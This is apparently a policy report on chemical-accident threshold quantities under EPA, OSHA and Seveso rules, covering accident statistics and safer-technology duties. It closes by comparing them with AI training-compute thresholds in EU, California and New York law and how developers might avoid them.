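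The benefit of substitution is less clear in some cases. Many oil refineries use hydrogen fluoride in alkylation, a process that makes a high-octane ingredient for petrol. The main established alternative uses sulphuric acid, which is far less likely to form a toxic cloud. But sulphuric acid causes severe burns, and the process consumes much more of it. Refineries often send the used acid away by truck or rail for regeneration. Switching would probably protect the neighbours but leave workers and drivers handling more corrosive liquid.

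### From an indirect push to a direct duty

A threshold has little influence on a company whose inventory is far above it. A refinery that uses hydrogen fluoride for alkylation, for example, cannot realistically get below EPA's 1,000-pound threshold without replacing the whole process.

Such a refinery can be directly required to study alternatives, in what EPA calls a safer technology and alternatives analysis. EPA prefers "inherently safer" measures, such as using less of a chemical, replacing it, using it in milder conditions or simplifying the process. It ranks passive safeguards next, then active ones, and finally written procedures. A threshold mostly encourages the first two inherently safer measures, since simplifying pipework or building a stronger wall does not bring a company below it.

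New Jersey has the longest-running state programme of this kind. Under its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, companies with listed chemicals must review inherently safer technology and explain why they consider any option infeasible, but the state does not require them to adopt the technology. Contra Costa County in California, which has several refineries, has similar rules.

EPA asked for comments on a national duty in 1995 but did not adopt one until January 2017, as part of its response to the explosion at West. It has changed its position repeatedly since then.

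| EPA action | Who must study alternatives | Must they adopt any? |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 rule | Program 3 processes in paper, petroleum and coal products, and chemical manufacturing | No |
| 2019 rule | Nobody | No |
| 2024 rule | Program 3 processes in petroleum and coal products, and chemical manufacturing | Yes, at some sites |
| 2026 proposal | New Program 3 processes in any industry | No |

The 2024 rule is the only one that requires facilities to do more than study safer options. Its strictest requirements apply to refineries that use hydrogen fluoride for alkylation, plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last full hazard analysis. By EPA's count, 662 facilities were in these groups in 2023. They must assess whether inherently safer options are practicable and then adopt at least one practicable passive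 measure, or something that protects people at least as well.

The requirement for independent audits after accidents has a similar history, and EPA has now proposed either abolishing it or limiting it to sites with two accidents in five years. *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* (Duvall, Lanham and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as a shift towards deregulation and performance-based compliance.

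### Does studying alternatives prevent accidents?

In 2019, EPA compared accident rates at sites regulated under New Jersey's state programme with the national rate, found they were no lower, and concluded that a national duty would probably not work. In 2022, after hearing from the state's environmental agency, it decided that the comparison was weak evidence either way, because the relevant industries in New Jersey had at most two accidents a year. It gave more weight to case studies, the Chemical Safety Board's views and its own engineers' judgement.

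The second reading of the statistics is more convincing. Suppose those industries would normally have ten accidents in a decade, and a new duty halves the expected number to five. Even if the duty did nothing, chance alone would produce five or fewer accidents about 7% of the time. A smaller effect would be almost impossible to detect. This does not show that the duty works, so EPA had to rely on judgement when it made its case in 2024.

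Accident rates are also a poor test of substitution. A company that replaces its only listed chemical leaves the programme and is no longer counted among the regulated sites, so their accident rate doesn't reflect its success. If a company replaces a very toxic chemical with a less toxic one, it may have as many leaks as before, but they will do less harm.

### The arguments over the 2024 duty

EPA justified the 2024 duty mainly by arguing that companies should look for safer designs before a disaster instead of waiting for an inspector to force them. It also said that a past accident is one of the best predictors of another, and that communities near clusters of plants had suffered more accidents. Environmental groups stress the number of people exposed. According to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, more than 175 million Americans live under the threat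 of chemical disasters, though that figure doesn't measure how likely a disaster is.

In 2026 EPA still accepts that clusters have more accidents, but says it knows of no case in which an accident at one refinery or chemical plant caused a release at its neighbour. This weakens the argument about chain reactions, but not the simpler argument that people who live beside several plants face the combined risk of all of them.

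EPA's strongest objection is cost. It estimates that the 662 facilities would spend about $209 million a year studying alternatives, assessing them and adopting measures. Accidents at these facilities cost an average of $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023, so the requirement would have to prevent about 75% of that damage to cover its cost. EPA knows of no evidence that it would prevent even half.

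The calculation leaves out harm that EPA did not express in money, and a ten-year average is a poor guide to disasters that might happen once in a century. If the duty prevented a quarter of the ordinary damage, or about $69 million a year, it would have to prevent the equivalent of one $14 billion disaster every hundred years to cover the remaining $140 million a year. An accident that killed 2,000 people, as at Bhopal, would exceed that if each death were valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use. Whether the duty is worth its cost therefore depends largely on whether it would prevent a very rare disaster.

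EPA also warns of "risk shifting", in which a new chemical or redesigned process introduces unrecognised hazards. The accident in Atchison shows that this concern is reasonable. It is a reason to study alternatives well, including their effects on transport and suppliers, and a company that changes its process without a study could also shift risk. The concern is a stronger objection to requiring companies to adopt an alternative, particularly when the safest option for one hazard makes another worse.

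For refineries, EPA cites estimates of $50 million to $900 million to modify or replace a hydrogen fluoride unit. Accidents at the 43 refineries in this group cost an average of $31.8 million each over ten years, and six refineries accounted for 89% of the total. Based on recorded damage alone, a $900 million replacement would rarely be worthwhile. However, the 2024 rule does not require a refinery to replace its unit if it can adopt a passive measure instead, so the upper estimate overstates the cost of complying. EPA also says that a company required to adopt whatever it finds practicable may avoid looking seriously at expensive options.

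### Limiting the duty to new plants

The 2026 proposal would require a study only for newly designed and built processes that start operating at least three years after the final rule takes effect. EPA expects this to cost $8.8 million a year. Studying processes at the design stage makes engineering sense. The National Research Council concluded in a 2012 report on methyl isocyanate that inherently safer choices are easiest to make early in design, when engineers can still change the chemistry or layout without tearing anything down. Companies would also have to report the options they rejected and their reasons, which could provide some of the evidence that EPA lacks.

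The weakness of exempting existing plants is that they hold the chemicals that threaten people now, and many will operate for decades. For these plants, EPA would rely on inspections and on enforcement action against companies with poor prevention programmes. This avoids burdening well-run sites, but it needs enough inspectors and usually means acting after an accident or a serious violation. EPA has asked for comments on keeping the duty only for existing processes at "heightened risk", such as those at sites with several serious violations or an accident that injured people outside the site. Requiring a study at those sites would be easier to justify than requiring one at every refinery and chemical plant, but a site with a clean record can still hold enough of a dangerous chemical to cause a catastrophe.

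The repeated changes may themselves discourage investment. The Texas Lawbook's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026) notes that every administration since Obama's has amended the programme, with Democrats tightening it and Republicans loosening it. A company that expects the next administration to repeal a duty has reason to delay redesigning a plant. The threshold quantities encourage safer chemicals less strongly but much more consistently, because the figures for chlorine and hydrogen fluoride have not changed since 1994.

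In October 2026, the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda still listed EPA's February revisions at the proposal stage. According to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the comment period closed in May with about 31,000 comments, and the law firm expected a final rule late in the year. Until EPA issues one, the 2024 rule remains in force, with a deadline of 10 May 2027 for studying safer alternatives.

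## Do threshold quantities track the severity of accidents?

The available evidence suggests that threshold quantities track the severity of accidents only loosely. Among the sites that EPA's RMP rule covers, those with more chemicals relative to the thresholds have more accidents, but there is little evidence that their typical accident is worse. Many serious accidents have involved chemicals that are on neither OSHA's list nor EPA's. Nobody knows how often serious accidents happen at sites just below a threshold, because the rules do not require anyone to report them.

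### Accidents at covered sites

A company's plan under the RMP rule must list the accidents of the previous five years that caused deaths, injuries or significant property damage on site, or any known harm, evacuation or sheltering off site. James Belke, an EPA engineer, did a preliminary analysis of the first plans in 2000. *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry* (Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues, 2003) covers the data more fully, and *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) adds a second round of plans.

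| | Plans filed 1999–2000 | Plans filed 2004–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 15,145 | 12,065 |
| Facilities with at least one accident | 1,173 (7.7%) | 774 (6.4%) |
| Accidents | 1,896 | 1,214 |
| Workers killed | 32 | 44 |
| Workers injured | 1,923 | 1,347 |
| Other people killed | 0 | 4 |
| Other people injured | 153 | 140 |
| People evacuated or sheltering | Over 220,000 | Over 323,000 |

In both rounds, more than 92% of facilities reported no accident in five years, so exceeding a threshold is a weak sign that a particular site will have one. Anhydrous ammonia was involved in the most accidents, 658 in the first round and 452 in the second, while about half of the 140 listed chemicals were involved in none. These counts mostly reflect how widely companies use each chemical, so they do not show whether EPA ranked the chemicals correctly.

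### A hazard index built from the thresholds

To test whether quantity matters among covered sites, Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe (2003), in *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release*, gave each facility in the first round a score:

H = Σ log₂(qᵢ / Tᵢ)

For each listed chemical, q is the largest quantity on site and T is EPA's threshold. A chemical held at its threshold adds nothing to the score, one held at twice the threshold adds 1, and one held at 32 times the threshold adds 5. Kleindorfer and colleagues summarise the results.

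| Hazard index | Facilities with an accident in five years | Facilities with a worker injury |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Less than 4% | About 3–4% |
| 50 to 150 | About 40% | About 30% |
| 300 to 400 | Close to 100% | 50–60% |

This relationship is very strong, but the index measures a site's complexity at least as much as the quantity of chemicals it holds. Because of the logarithm, a site with one chemical at a thousand times its threshold scores only about 10, and it would need more than a quadrillion times the threshold to score 50. A site with twenty chemicals, each at eight times its threshold, scores 60. The high scores therefore belong to sites with many listed chemicals, which are likely to be complicated plants with many pumps, valves and reactions that can go wrong.

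Accidents were also more common at facilities with more employees. Fewer than 3% of facilities with under ten employees had an accident, compared with almost 30% of those with about 1,000. Kleindorfer and colleagues conclude that, contrary to a common belief, small facilities are not the main source of accidents. However, the larger facilities have about ten times the risk but at least a hundred times as many workers, so their risk per worker is lower. The conclusion also applies only to small facilities that exceed a threshold, and those below it may differ.

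The index also relies on EPA's thresholds being correct. A site with 20,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate gets the same score as one with 5,000 pounds of chlorine, because each holds twice its threshold. If EPA set the threshold for methyl isocyanate too high, the index understates the hazard at sites that hold it. Testing the thresholds would require comparing accidents chemical by chemical, and most chemicals have been involved in too few accidents for that.

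### More accidents or worse ones?

A site with a higher index is more likely to have had an injury, but mainly because it is more likely to have had an accident. The number of facilities with an injury, as a share of those with an accident, fell as the index rose. It was close to 100% at the lowest scores, about 75% at an index of 50 to 150 (where about 30% of facilities had an injury and 40% had an accident), and between 50% and 60% at 300 to 400. These figures are approximate because they come from fitted curves, and few facilities had the highest scores. Still, if larger stocks made each accident more harmful, the share should rise with the index, especially since facilities with several accidents have more chances of an injury.

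The chances of at least two injuries and of more than $100,000 in property damage also rose with the index. But these are also chances per facility, so they combine the frequency of accidents with their severity. The reporting rule makes the two even harder to separate, because companies need to report only accidents that did some harm. Harmless leaks should therefore be missing from the data, whether the stock was small or large.

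One reason to expect a weak relationship is that thresholds concern the most that could escape, while most accidents release only part of what is on site. A broken hose may injure the same workers whether the tank behind it holds 20,000 pounds or 200,000. The size of the stock matters most when nearly all of it escapes. Because this is rare, a study of ordinary accidents can find no effect on severity even if very large stocks make catastrophes possible.

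Elliott and colleagues found that toxic chemicals were more strongly associated with worker injuries, and flammable ones with property damage. This is unsurprising, and it supports the Seveso practice of adding up health and physical hazards separately.

Among the 10,446 facilities that filed plans in both rounds, the average hazard index rose significantly between the rounds, yet the accident rate fell. Most of the fall was in accidents that injured employees and contractors. Accidents with effects off site did not become less common, and the severity of accidents did not change significantly. The RMP rule may have made these workplaces safer, or companies may have changed what they reported. Either way, other influences on the accident rate evidently outweighed the increase in stocks.

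### Why sites with similar stocks differ

In a study of 2,023 facilities belonging to 306 companies, Kleindorfer and colleagues found that the parent company's finances were related to accidents even after adjusting for the number of employees and the hazard index. The risk of injury was 12.2% higher for each doubling of the company's debt-to-equity ratio, and the risk of an accident was 1.9% lower for each additional billion dollars of annual sales. A heavily indebted company may spend less on safety because its creditors bear much of the loss if it fails, but the data do not prove that this is the cause.

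*Environmental justice* (Elliott, Wang and colleagues, 2004) distinguished "location risk", the risk that a community has a site with large volumes of hazardous chemicals, from the risk of an accident once the site is there. Counties with larger African-American populations faced more of both risks. Among facilities with similar hazards, those in counties that were at least 10% African-American had more accidents than those in counties that were less than 1% African-American.

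Quantity is a crude trigger, but everyday injury rates would probably be a worse way to identify dangerous sites. A later comparison of the first round of plans with the injury records that companies give OSHA found that facilities with severe chemical accidents had fewer everyday injuries per worker. Once the researchers adjusted for the hazard index, there was no statistically significant relationship.

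### A few accidents dominate the totals

Accidents fell by 36% between the two rounds of plans, while worker deaths rose from 32 to 44. Fifteen of the 44 died in a single explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005. They were in or near temporary trailers close to the unit that exploded, so the death toll depended on the position of the trailers as well as the amount of fuel that escaped.

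The first round has an even more extreme case. Of the 6,057 people treated without being admitted to hospital, 4,624 were treated after one accident in October 1995, when toxic vapour escaped from a railway tank car at a chemical plant in Bogalusa, Louisiana.

More recent data are similarly skewed. Cook, Guignet and colleagues (2026), in *Disproportionate Environmental Risks*, counted 2,275 reportable accidents between 2004 and 2019 at 17,437 facilities in the contiguous United States. Of these, 789 affected people or property off site and 260 injured people there. Those 260 accidents caused an average of 64 injuries each, but the median was one. One accident accounted for 15,020 of the injuries. It was almost certainly the 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, after which about 15,000 people sought medical help. Without it, the average falls to about six.

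Accidents are also concentrated at a few sites. Cook and colleagues found that 1,428 facilities had at least one accident and 1,061 had exactly one. The other 367, about 2% of all the facilities, therefore had 1,214 accidents, or 53% of the total. Every site in the data is above a threshold, so a previous accident is a much stronger warning sign than being above one, though regulators can use it only after that accident has happened.

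This concentration makes it difficult to judge thresholds by their results. If a study's data happen to include one disaster, the size of stocks may appear to have a very large effect, while the same study a year earlier would have found none. Excluding disasters as outliers makes the statistics more stable, but it removes the events that the rules exist to prevent.

### Accidents below the threshold

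The European Commission collects reports of major accidents in a database called eMARS. Member states must report an accident at a Seveso site if it meets any of several criteria, such as a death, injuries that put six people from the site in hospital for at least 24 hours, or €2 million of damage on site. They must also report any fire, explosion or leak that involves at least 5% of the upper-tier quantity, even if nobody is hurt.

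For chlorine, 5% of the upper-tier quantity is 1.25 tonnes, an eighth of the lower-tier quantity of 10 tonnes. European law therefore treats the loss of 1.25 tonnes at a covered site as a major accident. It does not cover a site that holds 9 tonnes of chlorine and nothing else dangerous, and the directive would not require a report even if that site lost its whole stock. Some countries voluntarily report accidents at uncovered sites. These reports can show that serious accidents happen there, but not how often.

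The 5% criterion also biases comparisons between large and small releases. eMARS should include large releases that did no harm, but small releases only if they did harm or a member state found them instructive. Small releases will therefore look more dangerous on average than they are, and a researcher who used eMARS to compare the quantity released with the number of casualties could easily underestimate the effect of quantity.

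American evidence is mostly indirect. In the propane accidents that EPA cited in 1999, small releases usually did little harm off site, which is consistent with a threshold that protects neighbours better than it protects workers. But a site with a small release may have held much more propane, so it was not necessarily below the threshold.

No national source provides the missing data. The Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center, a research centre at Texas A&M University, reviewed seven federal accident databases to see what information each could provide. EPA had already warned in 1995 that such databases were often incompatible, which made it hard to build a national picture of accidental releases.

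### Chemicals outside the lists

The evidence is much clearer for chemicals that have no threshold. In 2002 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board published a study of 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither the PSM standard nor the RMP rule covered.

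The study also cast doubt on how OSHA chose which reactive chemicals to regulate, which was by using the National Fire Protection Association's two highest reactivity ratings. Only about a tenth of the accidents involved a chemical with either rating, and about 60% involved chemicals that had no rating or the lowest one. The ratings mainly describe how unstable a substance is by itself, but many of the accidents happened because workers mixed two substances or let a process get too hot.

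This is a limit of lists as much as of quantities. A regulator could list both the acid and the bleach that reacted at Atchison, but a threshold low enough to prevent such a mistake would bring a very large number of businesses under the rule. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA and EPA cover reactive hazards more fully, taking account of process conditions and combinations of chemicals. A company would then have to find out how its own chemicals react. That is more useful than a longer list, but it is harder for an inspector to check than the contents of a tank.

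One such accident happened on 19 December 2007 at T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive using sodium metal. The reactor's cooling failed, and the batch became hot enough to start a second, more violent reaction that the company had not known about. The explosion killed four people and injured 32, of whom 28 were working at nearby businesses.

Neither sodium nor the additive is on OSHA's list of toxic and reactive chemicals or on EPA's list, so only the flammable ingredients could have brought the process under the PSM standard. Listing the additive might not have brought it under the standard either. The Chemical Safety Board estimated that the blast was equivalent to 1,400 pounds of TNT, little more than half of the 2,550 pounds on which OSHA based its thresholds for reactive chemicals. Yet the explosion injured more than two dozen people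 outside the company.

Quantity still played a part at T2. After the early batches, the company increased the batch size by a third, and a larger batch in the same reactor produces more heat for the cooling system to remove. A threshold would not have shown this, because it compares the amount with a fixed number of pounds rather than with the cooling capacity.

The 167 accidents are not a random sample. The board relied on existing records, which it considered incomplete, and deadly accidents are more likely to be recorded than minor ones. The study therefore cannot show what share of all serious accidents involve unlisted chemicals. But together with the ammonium nitrate explosion at West, it leaves little doubt that the lists miss a substantial number of serious accidents.

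### EPA's figures for 2014 to 2023

A few sites account for much of the accident costs behind EPA's 2026 proposal, as in earlier years. Six refineries account for about $1.2 billion, or 44%, of the $2.8 billion that accidents cost the 662 facilities with the strictest duties between 2014 and 2023. One more or one fewer accident on that scale would noticeably change EPA's comparison of costs and benefits.

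EPA says it wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the current standards reduce accidental releases. This describes the evidence fairly, but EPA's own records could hardly have supplied such data, because they contain only accidents at covered sites and several of the 2024 duties do not take effect until 2027. The lack of data is therefore not evidence that the duties fail.

Critics have used similar records to make the opposite claim. Earthjustice (2021) told EPA that there had been more than 142 incidents a year over the previous decade, or "one harmful disaster about every two and a half days", with no demonstrated decline. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2018) cited 458 incidents between 2014 and 2016. According to EPA (2020), critics objected to the 2019 rule by arguing that new data undermined the agency's claim that accident rates were falling.

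The number of incidents is broadly right, but "disaster" is the wrong word for most of them. The accidents that Cook and colleagues counted also average 142 a year, and about two thirds had no effect off site. For an earlier decade, the Union of Concerned Scientists cites EPA totals of 58 deaths and more than 17,000 people injured and needing medical treatment. The Richmond fire probably accounts for almost nine tenths of the injured.

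The critics are probably wrong about the count but right to be cautious about the trend. Cook and colleagues describe a decline in the annual number of reportable accidents between 2004 and 2019. The 458 incidents in three years, or 153 a year, seem to contradict this, but the two counts may use different definitions. In both early rounds of plans, 23.3% of the accidents had no reported consequences. If the same was true of the 458, about 117 a year would have caused reportable harm, which fits a decline.

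The number of registered facilities dropped by 7% between 2014 and 2023, so the number of accidents could have fallen by about as much even if the rate per facility had not changed. With an average of 142 accidents a year, random variation alone would often move the annual figure by 12 or more in either direction, so a comparison of two or three years is weak evidence of a real change.

Earthjustice also argues that EPA's data greatly undercount the harm to communities. Kleindorfer and colleagues offer some support for this. They arranged detailed interviews with seven groups of people involved in filing plans and found that companies differed in how they interpreted the questions, including how to calculate the quantity on site. The researchers suspected that companies were more likely to under-report hazards and accidents than to over-report them.

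This evidence does not settle whether the thresholds are set at the right level. The accident rate at covered sites can show whether those sites are improving, but not what is happening at a site with 2,400 pounds of chlorine, just under the EPA threshold.

### What kind of study would answer the question?

The obvious way to test whether the duties prevent accidents is to compare sites just above a threshold with sites just below it. Their stocks are almost equal, so a difference in accidents would suggest that the duties had an effect. If the duties prevent accidents, the sites just above should have fewer, even though they hold slightly more of the substance. A good threshold could therefore look pointless in the raw data, because the rule may have prevented the accidents that would have justified it.

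Comparing accidents at sites just above and just below a threshold would be fair only if companies did not choose which side they were on. Kleindorfer and colleagues attribute much of the fall from 15,145 to 12,065 facilities to companies that reduced their stocks or the concentration of their chemicals, or switched to safer materials. But they warn that some may have avoided filing by disconnecting pipes or making small changes to storage, with little benefit to the neighbours. They also suspect that a disproportionate number of the companies most eager to escape the rule did not think process safety was worth the money. In that case, sites just below a threshold would have more accidents because of who runs them, and a study that ignored this would wrongly attribute the difference to the rule.

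The other difficulty is sample size. Suppose that 4% of sites just below a threshold have a reportable accident in five years and that coverage halves this to 2%. A researcher would need about 1,100 sites on each side of the threshold for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible if the study combines several chemicals. Fatal accidents are much rarer. At most 32 accidents in the first round of plans killed workers, or about one for every 470 facilities. To detect a halving of that rate, the study would need more than 23,000 sites on each side, about twice as many as the whole programme covers.

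Differences between states could help with the problem of choice. Cook and colleagues note that Delaware has lower thresholds than EPA for many chemicals, so some of its sites have duties that similar sites in neighbouring states do not. They also cite a federal audit that found EPA inspected about 2% of RMP facilities in 2019, while Florida, which runs its own programme, inspects an average of 12% a year. Comparing such states would show whether the duties or the inspections matter more, but Delaware is too small to have many severe accidents.

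Testing whether harm rises with quantity needs a different study. A researcher could match each serious accident, whether at a covered or uncovered site, with several sites in the same industry that used the same chemical and had no accident. If thresholds identify the most dangerous sites, the accident sites should have held noticeably more of the chemical. The study would also need to record how much escaped in each accident and how many people were nearby, to separate the effect of the stock on the chance of an accident from its effect on the harm.

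The quality of management would be harder to measure than any of these. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006), in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems*, discuss the role of a site's safety management system in preventing rare, severe accidents. Testing that role requires a definition of an effective system, and a site can have written procedures that nobody follows.

EPA has known about some of the gaps for years. EPA (2015) evaluated whether concentrating inspections on high-risk facilities had changed the frequency and severity of accidents, and included a plan to improve the data on accidents and inspections. But better records from covered sites can't show what happens below the threshold. EPA would also need reports of serious accidents from sites below it, perhaps those with at least a tenth of a threshold quantity. Many of these sites already report their stocks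 under the 1986 planning law, so a short accident form would add little to their work.

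## Are training-compute thresholds for AI models the same kind of rule?

Three recent laws on artificial intelligence use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide which developers must take extra safety measures. A developer counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP) and compares the total with a number in the law, much as a plant manager compares a chlorine stock with the 1,500-pound threshold. But training compute is a much less direct measure of danger than the weight of a chemical, and what a given amount of compute can achieve changes every year. The provisions that set the AI thresholds do not mention chemicals, so the analogy is this report's, not the lawmakers'.

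### The thresholds in the European Union, California and New York

The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. It imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it.

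The extra duties include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. They took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is not among the most advanced or does not present systemic risks for some other reason, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The provider bears the burden of proof and must supply actual or forecast test results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. EPA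 took a similar position in 1994, when it refused to adjust its thresholds to account for safety equipment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A developer above it must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

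New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state.

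| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Effect of exceeding it | Presumption the provider can contest | Automatic coverage | Automatic coverage |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Can the law cover a model below it? | Yes, if the Commission designates it | No | No |

President Biden set the first training-compute threshold in October 2023, when he ordered companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

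### How much computing that is

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute. One uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H each chip's maximum speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed the chips actually achieve. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that. At this rate, 10²⁵ operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 chips. At an assumed but plausible rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $11 million and 10²⁶ about $112 million.

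The other method uses the model's design. For many language models, C is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold.

### What the AI and chemical thresholds have in common

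Both kinds of threshold let a company find out whether a law applies before anything goes wrong. A developer has to reserve chips months ahead, so the Commission expects it to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. Both also spare small users. A university laboratory or start-up usually cannot afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

Regulators have also based some thresholds of both kinds on common examples. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ operations, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. It based this figure on eight widely used models with about one billion parameters, which had taken between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train. It had proposed a different value but changed it after deciding that some of its original examples, small research models, were unrepresentative. EPA similarly based several of its threshold weights on the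 sizes of common drums and truckloads.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls the higher European figure an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted over time, and does not derive it from any estimate of harm. This objection is not decisive, because some of the chemical thresholds are rough too. OSHA's and EPA's thresholds for methyl isocyanate, for example, differ by a factor of forty. It matters more whether training compute ranks AI models roughly in order of danger.

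### From compute to capability, and from capability to harm

OSHA based its thresholds for toxic gases on crude assumptions, but people can measure both how a gas spreads and how it affects the body. A compute threshold also depends on two links, and neither is as well established.

Researchers have found that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern known as scaling laws. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) explains that California's threshold is based on this pattern. But compute has no equivalent of the concentration of a chemical that kills half a group of rats. Scaling laws mainly predict how accurately a model will predict text, and only for models built in similar ways. They do not show how much compute it takes before a model can help someone make a weapon. How much harm such a model does also depends on who uses it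 and how well others can defend themselves.

Training compute does not limit the size of an accident the way the amount of chlorine in a tank does. Training is finished before anyone uses the model, and the developer can then run one copy or a million. In this respect, training compute is more like a plant's annual use of a chemical, which EPA rejected as a trigger for its rule.

A compute figure also doesn't show what kind of model was trained. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech. It is above the 10²³ figure, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose because its abilities are so narrow. One number applies to all general-purpose models, much as EPA's 10,000 pounds applies to both hydrogen and propane. Of these measures, Biden's lower figure for biological data came closest to a separate threshold for each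 chemical.

### A moving relationship

The toxicity of chlorine does not change, although scientists' estimates of it do, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year as developers find better training methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. Its plausible range was 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to the requirement falling by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the yearly factor was about four.

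Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with ten times the threshold amount of compute. At the central rate, a developer could reproduce it with less than the threshold amount after about 27 months. It would take about 17 months at the fastest rate and almost four years at the slowest. These figures are only a guide, because the study measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall at a different rate.

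Meanwhile, the leading developers use more compute each year, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models, including some that are no longer among the most advanced. The two trends call for opposite corrections. Regulators should raise the threshold if they want to cover only the most advanced models, and lower it if they want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

The European law is closer to the first aim. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this is not a fixed level. A provider could therefore argue in a few years that its model is no longer among the most advanced, even if the model has lost none of its abilities. A chlorine tank would not be exempted because a neighbour had installed a larger one. Similarly, a model that could help someone cause 50 deaths,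 which is part of how California defines a catastrophe, does not become safer when a better model is released. There is still a case for concentrating on the newest models, since their abilities are the least understood.

### What counts towards the total

The AI laws count all the computation used over a model's development, whereas the chemical rules count the quantity present at one time. A waterworks can get below a threshold by ordering less chlorine, but a developer cannot reduce the compute it has already used. The AI laws also do not add up compute across different models, so a developer with ten models of 9 × 10²⁴ operations each does not reach the European threshold. Seveso's summation rule would combine ten comparable holdings of dangerous substances.

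The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but its guidelines make several exceptions.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests and evaluations of the model |
| Generating private synthetic data (text or images made by another model) | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
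| Training the parts of a merged model | Training a "parent" model used in distillation |
| | Failed experiments that only teach the staff something |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It also cannot avoid the threshold by training several models separately and merging them, much as the American rules treat connected tanks as one process.

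In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. This spares the many businesses that adapt a model for their own customers from being treated as providers. But it also means that the larger the original model, the more a company can modify it without becoming a provider. A company could use almost 10²⁶ operations, almost ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, to modify a model that originally took 3 × 10²⁶. Much less fine-tuning can be enough to weaken a model's safeguards, so the share of compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous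 a modification makes it.

California's rule is less clear. Its compute total includes fine-tuning that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". Curl thinks this probably includes the compute used to train the original model, and points out that Airbnb could then become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service. However, the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary compute to train the model. On a natural reading, that means the developer's own compute, so Airbnb would be outside the law. That reading would also exempt a company that turned a very capable open model into something more dangerous.

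### Ways around a compute threshold

The most discussed way to avoid a compute threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose training the teacher took 10²⁶ operations, generating private training data with it took 10²⁴, and training the student took 6 × 10²⁴. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total is 7 × 10²⁴, below the European threshold, although the student may be almost as capable as the teacher.

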